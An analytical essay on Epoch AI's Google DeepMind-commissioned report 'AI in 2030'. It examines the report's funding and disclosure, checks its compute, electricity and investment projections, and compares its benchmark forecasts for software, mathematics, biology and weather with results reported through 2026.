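# Epoch AI's 2025 report on AI in 2030, commissioned by Google DeepMind

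## What the report is and how it was funded

*AI in 2030: Extrapolating current trends* is a 119-page forecast of how artificial intelligence will develop up to the end of the decade. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that collects data on AI, published it on 16 September 2025 along with a shorter web version. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory and the developer of the Gemini models, commissioned and paid for the report. The report forecasts the spending and products of a handful of companies, including Google DeepMind. The cover of the full text names no author, though a notice on it refers to "the authors" in the plural. An online bibliography lists only Epoch researcher David Owen as the author of the web version, *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025).

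Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is based on the premise that AI improves mainly because developers use more computing power. If that is right, a forecaster can extend the recent growth in computing power, and in the money, data, chips and electricity behind it, to 2030 and then ask what models of that size will be able to do. Epoch looked for obstacles that would stop the growth before 2030 and found none it considered decisive. On current trends, the largest models of 2030 would take about 1,000 times the computing power of the largest in 2025, and the hardware to train them would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch expects such models, at a minimum, to be able to write complex scientific software from a plain-language description, help mathematicians turn sketches into formal proofs, and answer open-ended questions about laboratory protocols in biology. It declines to predict when AI will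 match a skilled human at every cognitive task, and it expects experiments and drug approvals to lag well behind research that people can do at a desk.

*Compute* is the amount of calculation that goes into building or running an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *Training* means building a model from data, with a program adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, the web version of the report, projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will use about 10²⁹ FLOP. The biggest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed over 3,000 years to do that much calculation. *Inference* means running the finished model, such as when a chatbot answers a question. It can also take a lot of compute, because newer reasoning models work through many intermediate steps before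 they answer. *Scaling* means improving AI by using more compute, along with the chips, data and power this requires.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. One example is FrontierMath, which Epoch built with funding from OpenAI. According to Epoch's page for *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it contains hundreds of original mathematics problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. The 2030 report relies heavily on benchmarks because Epoch extends the trend in past scores to predict which abilities more compute will bring.

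### Epoch and its paid work

Epoch began in 2022 as an effort to gather and organise data on AI models, according to *What is Epoch?* (2025) by its director, Jaime Sevilla. He names *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* as its most cited paper, so the 2030 report continues the work Epoch started with. Epoch has since added databases of chips and supercomputers, its own benchmarks, evaluations of other organisations' models, and consulting. Until early 2025 it operated under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that gives a project legal status. It then became an independent nonprofit with its own board, whose members at the start of 2026 were Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra, Maria de la Lama and Sevilla.

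Epoch makes no policy recommendations and takes no position on whether AI progress is good or bad. Its staff disagree on that question, and some have left to act on their views. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder, started Apollo Research, which studies the risk that AI systems scheme against their developers. Another co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, which creates data for automating people's work.

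Epoch AI gives away most of its research but also sells research to companies, governments and investors. It says the fees subsidise its public work and that clients help it spot urgent questions and improve its results. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, to avoid accidentally subsidising its clients. Sevilla named Google as one such client in June 2025, three months before the 2030 report came out.

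### The terms of the commission

The full text and the web version carry the same notice, which names Google DeepMind as the client and says that the opinions and conclusions are the authors' own and that the company might not share or endorse them. This distances the company from the forecasts but does not quite establish the authors' editorial independence, meaning their right to decide what the report says regardless of who paid for it.

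Epoch was more explicit about its editorial control in other paid work from the same period. Google commissioned *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, a study of one of its own models, and the notice includes the sentence "Epoch maintained editorial control over the output." *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, done for Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has a nearly identical sentence. The 2030 report has no such sentence, though this may mean nothing. Epoch lists full editorial independence among its criteria for accepting clients, and the report's notice attributes the conclusions to the authors, which also suggests independence. But readers can only infer from a general policy whether Google DeepMind had any say over the text.

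The report discloses on its first page that Google DeepMind commissioned it. This is in line with Epoch AI's promise to be open about industry sponsorship, made in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* after a dispute over OpenAI's funding of that benchmark. Epoch was less careful in its September 2025 newsletter, which summarised the findings without mentioning the sponsor (Epoch AI, 2025), so only subscribers who clicked through would have learned of it.

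The next public statement came in January 2026. In its impact report for the previous year, Epoch AI (2026) wrote that Google DeepMind had commissioned both the 2030 report and a second work, known as the "Rosetta Stone" paper. The second work deals with a nuisance in measuring AI progress. Models soon score close to 100% on any given benchmark, after which it cannot separate good models from better ones, and many pairs of models never sat the same tests at all. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put them all on one scale. They gave each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*, and assumed that

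score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%, and α, which differs between benchmarks, sets how steeply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. They then chose the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch went on to build its public index of model capabilities on this method. The paper acknowledges Google DeepMind's financial support, and two of its five authors, Samuel Albanie and Rohin Shah, work there. The 2030 report credits no co-author from the client.

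Epoch AI's *Funders* page has one entry for Google DeepMind in 2024/25, which reads "Joint report" and gives no sum. It is unclear whether this refers to the 2030 forecast, the Rosetta Stone paper, or both commissions. The word "report" fits the forecast better, but "joint" fits the Rosetta Stone paper, because only that paper has authors from both organisations. Epoch warns that the page may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000, so one of the two may be missing because it was small, but this is a guess.

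Epoch also publicly thanked two people at Google DeepMind, Séb Krier and Juan Mateos-Garcia, for "feedback and support" on the report. Krier leads policy development and strategy at the company, according to a Knight First Amendment Institute profile, *Séb Krier*. Mateos-Garcia's job title on Bluesky is "Impact data analyst at Google DeepMind". Judging by their titles, both work more on AI policy and the effects of AI than on building models.

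Neither Epoch nor Google DeepMind has released the contract or the price. They also have not explained who chose the questions, or whether Google DeepMind had the right to comment on drafts and ask for changes. Given the thanks for "feedback", at least two people at Google DeepMind probably saw some of the work before publication. It is not known what they said or whether Epoch changed anything as a result.

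Google DeepMind does not appear to have explained why it wanted the report either. Shah told Epoch AI that the company uses the method in the Rosetta Stone paper to understand the capabilities of its internal models, which at least partly explains its interest in that paper. The evidence for the 2030 report is only circumstantial, and most of it concerns the choice of subject. Epoch AI says it narrowed the second half of the report to scientific research and development because the effects of AI in general were too broad a question and several leading developers have made this area an explicit goal. But a footnote there links to an article in Epoch's own newsletter arguing that most of AI's value will come from broad automation, not research.

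Google DeepMind had been promoting AI for science for some time. Mateos-Garcia co-wrote a long essay on the subject with four others, *A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), and publicised it by claiming that "AI for science could be more impactful than chatbots". An appendix to the 2030 report covers how AI might cut greenhouse gas emissions, and the bibliography includes Google's posts on fuel-saving routes in Google Maps and on tracing methane by satellite.

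It is plausible that Google DeepMind influenced the choice of topics, but the evidence is weak. Epoch AI cites the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, as having the same interest in science. Epoch also had a practical reason to choose science, because its method requires benchmarks and research tasks are more likely than most other work to have them.

### The commission beside Epoch's other income

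Epoch AI received far more from donations than from Google DeepMind, whatever the company paid. It raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators in 2025, 40% more than the year before, and spent $5 million. It had 21 full-time staff at the time of its impact report. The 2025 donations for which it lists amounts add up to almost $10 million alone, including about $8.6 million from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

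The difference between the two figures, about $300,000, looks too low to be the income from more than a dozen client projects at consultants' rates. Epoch may also spread large grants over several years in its accounts, in which case the figures are not comparable. Even so, grants clearly bring in far more than clients do. Coefficient Giving's listed grants to Epoch since 2022 total about $47.8 million, and the latest, $22.7 million in October 2026, is more than four times what Epoch spent in all of 2025. Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio, so client fees are not its only financial tie to the industry.

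Google DeepMind looks more important as a client by number of projects than by dollars. Epoch AI reported 13 commissioned research projects and consultations for 2025, and it mentions the same number of engagements by name. Google DeepMind paid for three of the named engagements, more than any other client. They were the 2030 report, the Rosetta Stone paper and an evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. For the evaluation, Epoch AI ran the model on FrontierMath manually and hired two mathematicians to try it on their own problems. It found record scores of 29% on the benchmark's three lower tiers and 10% on Tier 4, the hardest, but also found that the model repeatedly cited mathematical literature that did not exist or did not contain the stated results.

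Epoch AI also wrote an article with Google DeepMind's AI Policy Perspectives team, on the difficulties of regulating AI by the compute it uses. Epoch listed the article in the same newsletter in which it announced the 2030 report, and mentions no payment for it.

Google DeepMind hired Epoch AI again in 2026 to test its AI co-mathematician, a system of AI agents meant to assist mathematicians in research. Epoch AI ran the test blind that spring, using Tier 4 of FrontierMath. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%. That score is for an older version of FrontierMath. In June, Epoch AI released a new version to address errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 12 in Tier 4 and removing seven more. Epoch AI does not say how much it was paid for this work or for the 2025 model evaluations.

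## How the report projects compute, investment and electricity

Before Epoch extends a trend to 2030, it measures the recent growth rate and looks for a compelling bottleneck that would end the growth. Its main argument for extending trends is the track record. Epoch AI points out that anyone who had extended the 2020 trend in training compute would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 fairly accurately. These are the rates it measured, with what each comes to over five years:

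| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | 4-5x | 1,024-3,125x |
| Cost of training a leading model | 2-3x | 32-243x |
| AI company revenue | about 3x | 243x |
| Training data | 2.7x | 143x |
| Installed AI chip capacity | 2.3x | 64x |
| Power for the largest training runs | 2.1x | 41x |

Epoch bases its forecast for the largest training runs of 2030 on these rates: 10²⁹ FLOP, a 1,000-fold increase. The chip clusters for these runs would cost about $200 billion and draw up to about 10 gigawatts (GW), more than all but the largest power plants generate. The web version of the report gives the cost only as "over $100B".

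### Checking the projections against each other

The 1,000-fold increase assumes growth at the bottom of Epoch's range for training compute, since 5x a year would give more than 3,000-fold. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A thousand times that is 5 × 10²⁹, five times the report's figure for 2030. Compute only has to grow 2.9x a year to get from Grok 4 to 10²⁹ in five years, so the forecast of 10²⁹ is much safer than the forecast of a 1,000-fold increase.

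Growth could well slow to about that rate, because part of the past increase came from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that runs have lengthened by 1.4x a year since 2020 and would reach about nine months around 2027. If a run lasted longer than that, a rival who started later with better chips and algorithms would probably finish with a better model. The 2030 report cites signs that runs have already settled at about two months. If runs stop getting longer and developers do not add chips faster to compensate, growth of 4-5x a year falls to 2.9-3.6x.

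The supply of chips sets another limit. In 2025 a single leading run occupied about 2.5% of the world's installed AI chip capacity, which Epoch takes to mean that training has room to grow faster than the stock of chips. The room does not last long. If a run takes as long in 2030 as it did in 2025, then

share of capacity in 2030 = 2.5% × (*g* / 2.3)⁵,

where *g* is the yearly growth in training compute. At 4x a year the share is about 40%, and at 5x it is 121%, which is impossible. So the top of Epoch's range cannot hold on the report's own figures, unless runs get much longer, which Epoch does not expect. Even 40% would leave little for rival developers' training, since Epoch expects at least half of all capacity to go to inference.

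Chip supply has since grown faster than Epoch assumed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute capacity grew 2.6x over a more recent year. If capacity kept growing 2.6x a year to 2030, the largest training run would need about 22% of it if the run's compute grew 4x a year, and 66% at 5x a year. Growth of 5x a year, the top of the range, would then be possible, though it still looks unlikely.

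The 10 GW figure has a different problem, which is that it looks too high. Epoch put the power draw of the largest runs in 2025 at over 100 MW. At 2.1x growth a year, 100 MW becomes about 4 GW by 2030, and reaching 10 GW would require starting from about 245 MW. Recent prices also fit the lower figure better. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), lenders committed $34.5 billion for at least slightly over a gigawatt's worth of Google's AI chips for Anthropic, and about $15.2 billion for data centres that can power 1.43 GW of equipment. Chips and data centres together therefore cost roughly $45 billion per gigawatt, so $200 billion would buy about 4.4 GW and 10 GW would cost about $450 billion. The comparison is rough, because it uses one company's deals and leaves out whatever the builders paid from their own funds.

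The report puts AI's share of the world's electricity in 2030 at 1.2% in its summary and 2.4% in a worked calculation. The calculation starts from 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2023, assumes that consumption doubles every year, and reaches 640 TWh in 2030. But 640 TWh is only six doublings, and there are seven years between 2023 and 2030. Seven doublings give 1,280 TWh, close to 5% of the world total.

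Projections from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, suggest a total nearer to Epoch's original figures. In April 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected that electricity use by all data centres would grow from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of global demand. In November the agency again warned that demand could double by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). If AI accounted for three quarters of the increase in the April projection, it would add about 350 TWh, or about 1.1% of the world's electricity, to what it already uses. On that assumption, Epoch's 1.2% looks a little low. The 5% that its doubling assumption actually implies looks far too high, because it exceeds the IEA's figure for all data centres.

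### The bottlenecks Epoch considered

When Epoch wrote the report, many people thought that scaling had stopped improving AI models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that GPT-4.5, a very large model OpenAI released in February 2025, had disappointed many of them. Epoch replies that "hitting a wall" can mean several things. One is that the scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to how well a model predicts the next word, have failed, but Epoch found little public evidence of that. Another is that the laws hold but useful abilities no longer keep pace. Against this, Epoch notes that GPT-4.5 scored about 20% higher than its predecessor GPT-4o on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, while a tenfold increase in compute had typically brought a 14% gain. Epoch accepts only the weaker claim that scaling is getting harder to carry out.

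Much better evidence on this came in November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the data as support for the view in the title. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, went further. In this analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, they fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. (Cotra was on Epoch's board at the start of 2026, so this is not an entirely outside check.)

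Steady scaling alone would not produce such a bend. A typical scaling law has the form

*L* = *E* + *A* / *C*ᵇ,

where *L* is loss, *C* is compute, *E* is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and *A* and *b* are positive constants. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly improvement gets smaller. For it to get seven times larger, OpenAI must have increased compute much faster than before, found better methods, or both.

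In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In gw's view, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and put two years of research into one model around March 2026, when the line bends. If so, the steep part reflects a one-time recovery and is a poor basis for a forecast. This explanation seems plausible, and it also points to a risk in Epoch's method, since a forecaster who extrapolated the growth rate from either period would have been wrong about the other.

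A curve published by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* shows that the company's loss has also fallen over time. Neither company's data show a plateau. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so it cannot be used to judge whether that stage is still improving models.

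Developers might also run out of text. Epoch puts the stock of public text written by people at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and thinks that training could use it up before 2027. It replies that images, video and audio might increase the stock tenfold or more, and that models can generate training data themselves. But if training data grows 2.7x a year, a tenfold increase lasts only about 2.3 years. That would not quite sustain the trend to 2030 if the text ran out before 2027.

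The projection therefore depends heavily on synthetic data, meaning data that models generate. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. By one estimate Epoch cites, the Chinese company DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of problems written by people into trillions of tokens of training data for its R1 model. Epoch admits that the benefits might not extend to every subject, because a model may not be able to generate good examples of abilities it lacks. Loss fell in OpenAI's tests on computer code, which suggests that a shortage of text had not held back pretraining by late 2026, at least for code.

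Epoch concedes that developers may be unable to organise training runs that need more than a few gigawatts by 2030. Still, it expects no power bottleneck before 2028, because developers can split a run between several sites and install solar panels with batteries, or gas generators that need no grid connection. Construction has kept up so far. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the capacity of the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The biggest sites are approaching 1 GW, and a site of that size takes about two years to build.

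An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If Colossus 2 spent two months on one run at 40% of its peak speed, it would do about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times the total for Grok 4. The largest run would reach roughly this size in late 2026 if compute grew 4x a year from Grok 4. So the hardware is on trend, but it is unclear whether anyone has used it for such a run. Epoch AI says it has limited data on the compute behind leading closed models since early 2025, which makes the report's central projection hard to check. The grid may also become a tighter limit than Epoch expected. Euronews reports that the IEA expects data centre growth to strain electricity networks.

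Companies may also need their chips to serve customers, leaving fewer for training. Inference already took 60-80% of compute at the large developers Epoch looked at. But Epoch argues that neglecting training would waste money, because a better-trained model needs less inference to do the same work. In its example, a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times the training can replace nine tenths of the inference, the developer gets the same results from 10 units of each, and the total falls from 101 to 20. The saving depends on the trade-off still being available at much larger scales, which Epoch says is difficult to forecast. Newer hardware should ease this competition for chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6x.

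### Money and the economic model

Epoch calls investment a key uncertainty because every other input costs money. It argues that if AI companies' revenue keeps growing at about 3x a year, it will reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, enough to match the cost of the clusters.

Anthropic has grown much faster than that. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, about twelve times the $1.38 billion of a year earlier, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's filing. Growth is slowing. Revenue rose about 47% on the previous quarter, after rising 144% the quarter before, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). But growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by about 4.7 in a year.

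OpenAI's revenue growth is closer to Epoch's rate. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's revenue had grown 3.4x a year since it passed $1 billion on an annual basis. In the same article, Epoch called extending recent trends "an aggressive way to forecast revenues" because such high growth often slows as companies get larger. The 2030 report nevertheless uses an extension of recent trends as its baseline.

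Spending has also grown faster than Epoch projected. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the biggest cloud companies were on course for nearly $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, more than three times what Epoch expects one training cluster to cost in 2030. Epoch has raised its estimate of growth in training costs from 2-3x a year to 3.5x. Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on compute and infrastructure and made an operating loss of $567 million. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Those commitments make a sudden cut in spending less likely, but they would make one more painful if revenue stalled.

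Investors have shown little sign of withdrawing. In August 2026 Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Most of the lenders also had backing from Anthropic's suppliers. Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of the debt for chips, and it profits when Anthropic installs more of them. Google backed the data centre rents. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee, which also ranks lower for repayment. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the near term, but a fall in demand for AI would cut the suppliers' sales just as lenders called on their guarantees.

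The long-term case for investment needs AI to add a great deal to the economy, and Epoch uses a simple model to estimate how much. It divides work into equal tasks, of which people could do about 34% remotely in the United States, and treats these as the tasks that AI could speed up. Doubling output in a tenth of them would add 1-2% to GDP. Epoch describes the model in words, but a standard production function gives nearly the same results:

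*Y* = *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6, with *L* = [(1 − *s*) + *s* × 2^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*).

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is effective labour, and *s* is the share of all tasks in which AI doubles output. The exponent 0.6 is roughly labour's share of income. Remote tasks are 34% of all tasks, so if AI doubles output in a tenth of them, *s* is 3.4%. *ρ* measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If tasks are perfect substitutes (*ρ* = 1), effective labour rises by 3.4% and GDP by 2.0%. If tasks strongly depend on each other (*ρ* = −1), GDP rises by only 1.0%. Epoch gives the example of a software company that doubles its programming but not its sales and advertising, so its revenue doesn't double. Doubling output in half of all remote tasks raises *s* to 17% and GDP by 5.5-9.9%, close to Epoch's 6-10%.

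Epoch says that a GDP gain of 1-2% would be worth trillions of dollars, which is true only for the world as a whole. In the United States, which the 34% figure describes, 1-2% of GDP is roughly $300-700 billion. Epoch replies that countries with less remote work also contribute less to world GDP. A bigger difficulty is that the model measures what the economy gains rather than what AI companies earn. Epoch finds its revenue projections broadly consistent with a GDP gain of about 1%, but if AI companies collected a sum as large as the whole gain, their customers would have little reason to pay. The investment therefore makes sense only if the gains exceed the lower estimate or investors are willing to wait for larger ones. The model doesn't predict when the gains would arrive, and Epoch notes that online sales took about a decade to match the IT investments of 1999.

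Epoch AI has since become more doubtful that compute can keep growing this fast. In May 2026 it estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15-20% of the world's working AI compute, and that leading developers' compute was growing about 4x a year while the world's stock grew about 3x. Starting from 20%, two companies growing at that pace would use about 80% of the world's AI compute within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as total supply. Sustaining 4x growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

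The newsletter does not contradict the report outright, since the slowdown might arrive only around 2030, but it describes a limit that the report did not treat as decisive. Epoch AI has not added this doubt to its public dashboard, where in November 2026 it still wrote that the trends in training compute, costs and power "appear set to continue through 2030".

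## How the report predicts what AI will be able to do

In a one-page appendix, Epoch AI explains how it extends benchmark scores into the future. It chooses benchmarks that bear closely on a field of research, such as real programming problems for software engineering, and gathers scores from leaderboards and announcements of notable models. It keeps only scores that were plausibly the best when the models came out, so each remaining point marks a record. Then it rescales the scores so that 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfection:

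*s* = (score − chance) / (perfect score − chance).

On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25%, so a raw score of 70% becomes 60%.

Next, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve to the records over time. It describes the curve only in words, but the usual formula is

*s*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *t* is the date, *t*₀ is the date at which the score passes 50%, and *k* sets how steeply the curve climbs. On this curve the ratio of success to failure, *s* / (1 − *s*), grows by the same factor every year. Suppose the best score is 20% one year and 70% the next. The ratio has gone from 1:4 to 7:3, a rise of about 9.3 times. Another year at that pace brings it to nearly 22:1, or 96%, so the score passes 95% about 11 months after it reached 70%. It takes another nine months to reach 99%, so the date at which a benchmark is "solved" depends a good deal on where one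 sets the bar.

Finally, Epoch draws a 90% prediction interval around the curve. If the curve is right and scores are normally distributed around it, nine out of ten new records should fall inside the interval. Epoch warns that the true uncertainty is larger, because the interval doesn't account for the chance that progress stops following the curve.

This calculation leaves out compute, although Epoch's main argument is that compute drives progress. Time can stand in for compute as long as compute grows steadily. But if growth slowed from 4x a year to 2.9x and compute alone drove the scores, the 11 months in the example would become nearly 15, and a curve fitted to dates would not show the delay. The possible bottlenecks in the first half of the report therefore don't change any of the predicted dates in the second half.

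Using time is practical because better algorithms and data also raise scores, and a curve over time includes their effects without anyone having to measure them. Compute is only a moderately good predictor anyway. On the science test GPQA, it accounts for a little under half of the variation between models (*R*² = 0.45). However, forecasts based on time can't test Epoch's theory, because scores that rise as predicted show that progress was steady but not what caused it.

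### The forecasts for four fields

| Field | Forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | SWE-bench Verified solved in 2026, RE-Bench in 2027 | Fitted curves |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath solved as early as 2027 | Fitted curve |
| Mathematics | AI proves substantial results autonomously: "plausible" before 2030 | Judgement |
| Molecular biology | Open-ended questions about laboratory protocols solved by 2030 | Fitted curve, with large uncertainty |
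| Molecular biology | Few if any drugs approved by 2030 owe anything to today's AI | Length of clinical trials |
| Weather | Better forecasts, especially of rare events | Recent results and researchers' views |

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems that users or developers reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, and hidden tests check its repair. When Epoch wrote the report, the best score was around 70%. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is harder, with seven open-ended tasks in AI research engineering on which 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. Epoch expected AI to handle many everyday programming tasks once models had solved benchmarks like these, but was unsure how much human supervision more open-ended work would need.

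FrontierMath requires answers that a computer can check, usually a number or a simple expression. Epoch saw a risk that a model might find some numbers by brute force, without the intended reasoning. Mathematicians told Epoch that a model able to solve the benchmark could check calculations, test conjectures and do routine technical work. Several also wanted help with formalisation, which means rewriting a proof in a language that lets a computer verify every step. Few researchers had tested models on this systematically, so Epoch had less data for its forecast that AI would help to formalise proof sketches than for its programming forecast.

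In biology, Epoch treated specialised tools separately from general assistants. Tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had already changed research. Epoch expected models to solve PoseBusters, a test of how small molecules fit into proteins, within a few years. It was much less sure about predicting whether any two proteins interact, where false positives were common. For general assistants, it used ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures, and removed the multiple-choice answers to make the test harder.

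The report can forecast drug approvals without extrapolating a trend, because a new drug typically takes eight years to get through trials and approval. Most drugs approved by 2030 were therefore already in trials when the report came out. Epoch says older kinds of AI may have helped find some of them. It also sees large gains later, because about half of the remaining candidates fail in each of three trial phases, so only about one in eight gets through. If AI-designed drugs failed 40% of the time in each phase, more than one in five would get through.

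Epoch's prediction about weather forecasting is the vaguest. It gave no accuracy target, so the prediction will be hard to score in 2030. AI models already beat traditional methods by 10-30% on variables such as temperature and wind. GenCast, one of the leading models, produces a forecast in eight minutes on a single chip, while the best conventional methods take hours on a supercomputer. But AI models learn from past weather records that conventional models helped to reconstruct, so they don't fully replace those models. Epoch expected progress in predicting hurricanes and other rare events if researchers could collect more data.

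### The productivity estimate

Epoch also predicts that AI assistants will raise researchers' day-to-day productivity by at least 10-20%, not counting experiments. The figure comes from field experiments in which Cui and colleagues studied software developers using Copilot, a tool that suggests code, from late 2023.

Of seven studies that Epoch AI cites, six found that AI made developers 20-70% faster or more productive. The seventh, by Becker and colleagues at METR, found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers by about 20%. Epoch AI acknowledges that this study "has a claim to the most thorough methodology", but uses a 20% improvement as its starting point.

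A 10-20% gain from assistants is a reasonable guess for 2030, given five more years of progress, but it is not a safe minimum. A minimum should hold even if the least favourable good evidence is right, and here that evidence was arguably also the best. The web version drops the words "at minimum" and predicts that assistants will "eventually lead to" a gain of 10-20%, so its readers could mistake Epoch's lower bound for its best guess.

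The gain also applies only to part of a researcher's work. If a biologist spends half the week in the lab and becomes 20% more productive in the other half, a week's work takes only about 8% less time.

### What the method cannot predict

Epoch AI does not try to predict when AI will reach human-level general intelligence, partly because benchmarks may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI. A model that solved every existing benchmark might still fall short of an expert. For example, no benchmark thoroughly covered large, open-ended software projects such as building a new database from a loose description.

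The method also works only once models have made some progress. While they score no better than chance, many different dates for when scores will start to rise fit the data equally well. Epoch gave "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as an example of a task without measurable progress. It is therefore relying on judgement when it calls autonomous proof plausible before 2030, and the mathematicians it cites were divided. Richard Borcherds, who won the Fields Medal, guessed that AI would overtake humans at research in about ten years.

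Extrapolating from past benchmark scores also fails to predict breakthroughs in method. Epoch gives the example of reasoning models, which suddenly raised scores on several benchmarks. Many researchers had expected AI to make better use of compute at inference, but they could not have predicted from past scores when it would happen.

### How the forecasts compare with 2026

AI improved at mathematics faster than Epoch expected. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest tier, was about 5% in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had written that models could solve FrontierMath "as early as 2027", so this result came at least three months before the earliest date it gave.

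An S-shaped curve would have come close even with little data. A curve drawn through the 5% of July 2025 and the 48% that Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician scored in spring 2026 reaches 95% around early 2027. This is a rough check because Epoch corrected the benchmark between those two scores. Still, it suggests that the method worked tolerably well once scores had reached the middle of the range, where Epoch says it is most useful.

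In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude got far ahead of him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

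Epoch's forecast for mathematicians is still correct, because Epoch presented it as a minimum. It said that AI would at least help to turn proof sketches into formal proofs by 2030, and AI did that and far more. The proof is not a clear example of the autonomous theorem-proving that Epoch called plausible, since Alpöge steered the early work. But the minimum was a poor guide to what was coming, and a university that had planned its mathematics department around "a helpful assistant" would have been badly unprepared for 2026.

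Judging by reported scores, Epoch's date for SWE-bench Verified was right. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, and Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards for general release, scored 95.0%, according to R&D World (2026). Other forecasters had expected faster progress. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* says the group's own scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the real figure was 74.5%, and that respondents to a forecasting survey expected 88% by the end of that year. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that two staff members who did well in the survey overall did worst on RE-Bench, again because they expected too much progress.

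Progress toward 95% was uneven. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose from 74.9% in the summer of 2025 to 80.9% in February 2026. Extending those six months along an S-shaped curve would have predicted 95% in spring 2028, but Anthropic got there in about four months. Epoch's forecast, which used a longer run of data, was much more accurate than a forecast from those six months alone would have been.

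It is less clear what the 95% measures. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct repairs for not using a function name that the problem never mentioned. OpenAI also found that leading models from three companies could recall details of the problems or their official solutions, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

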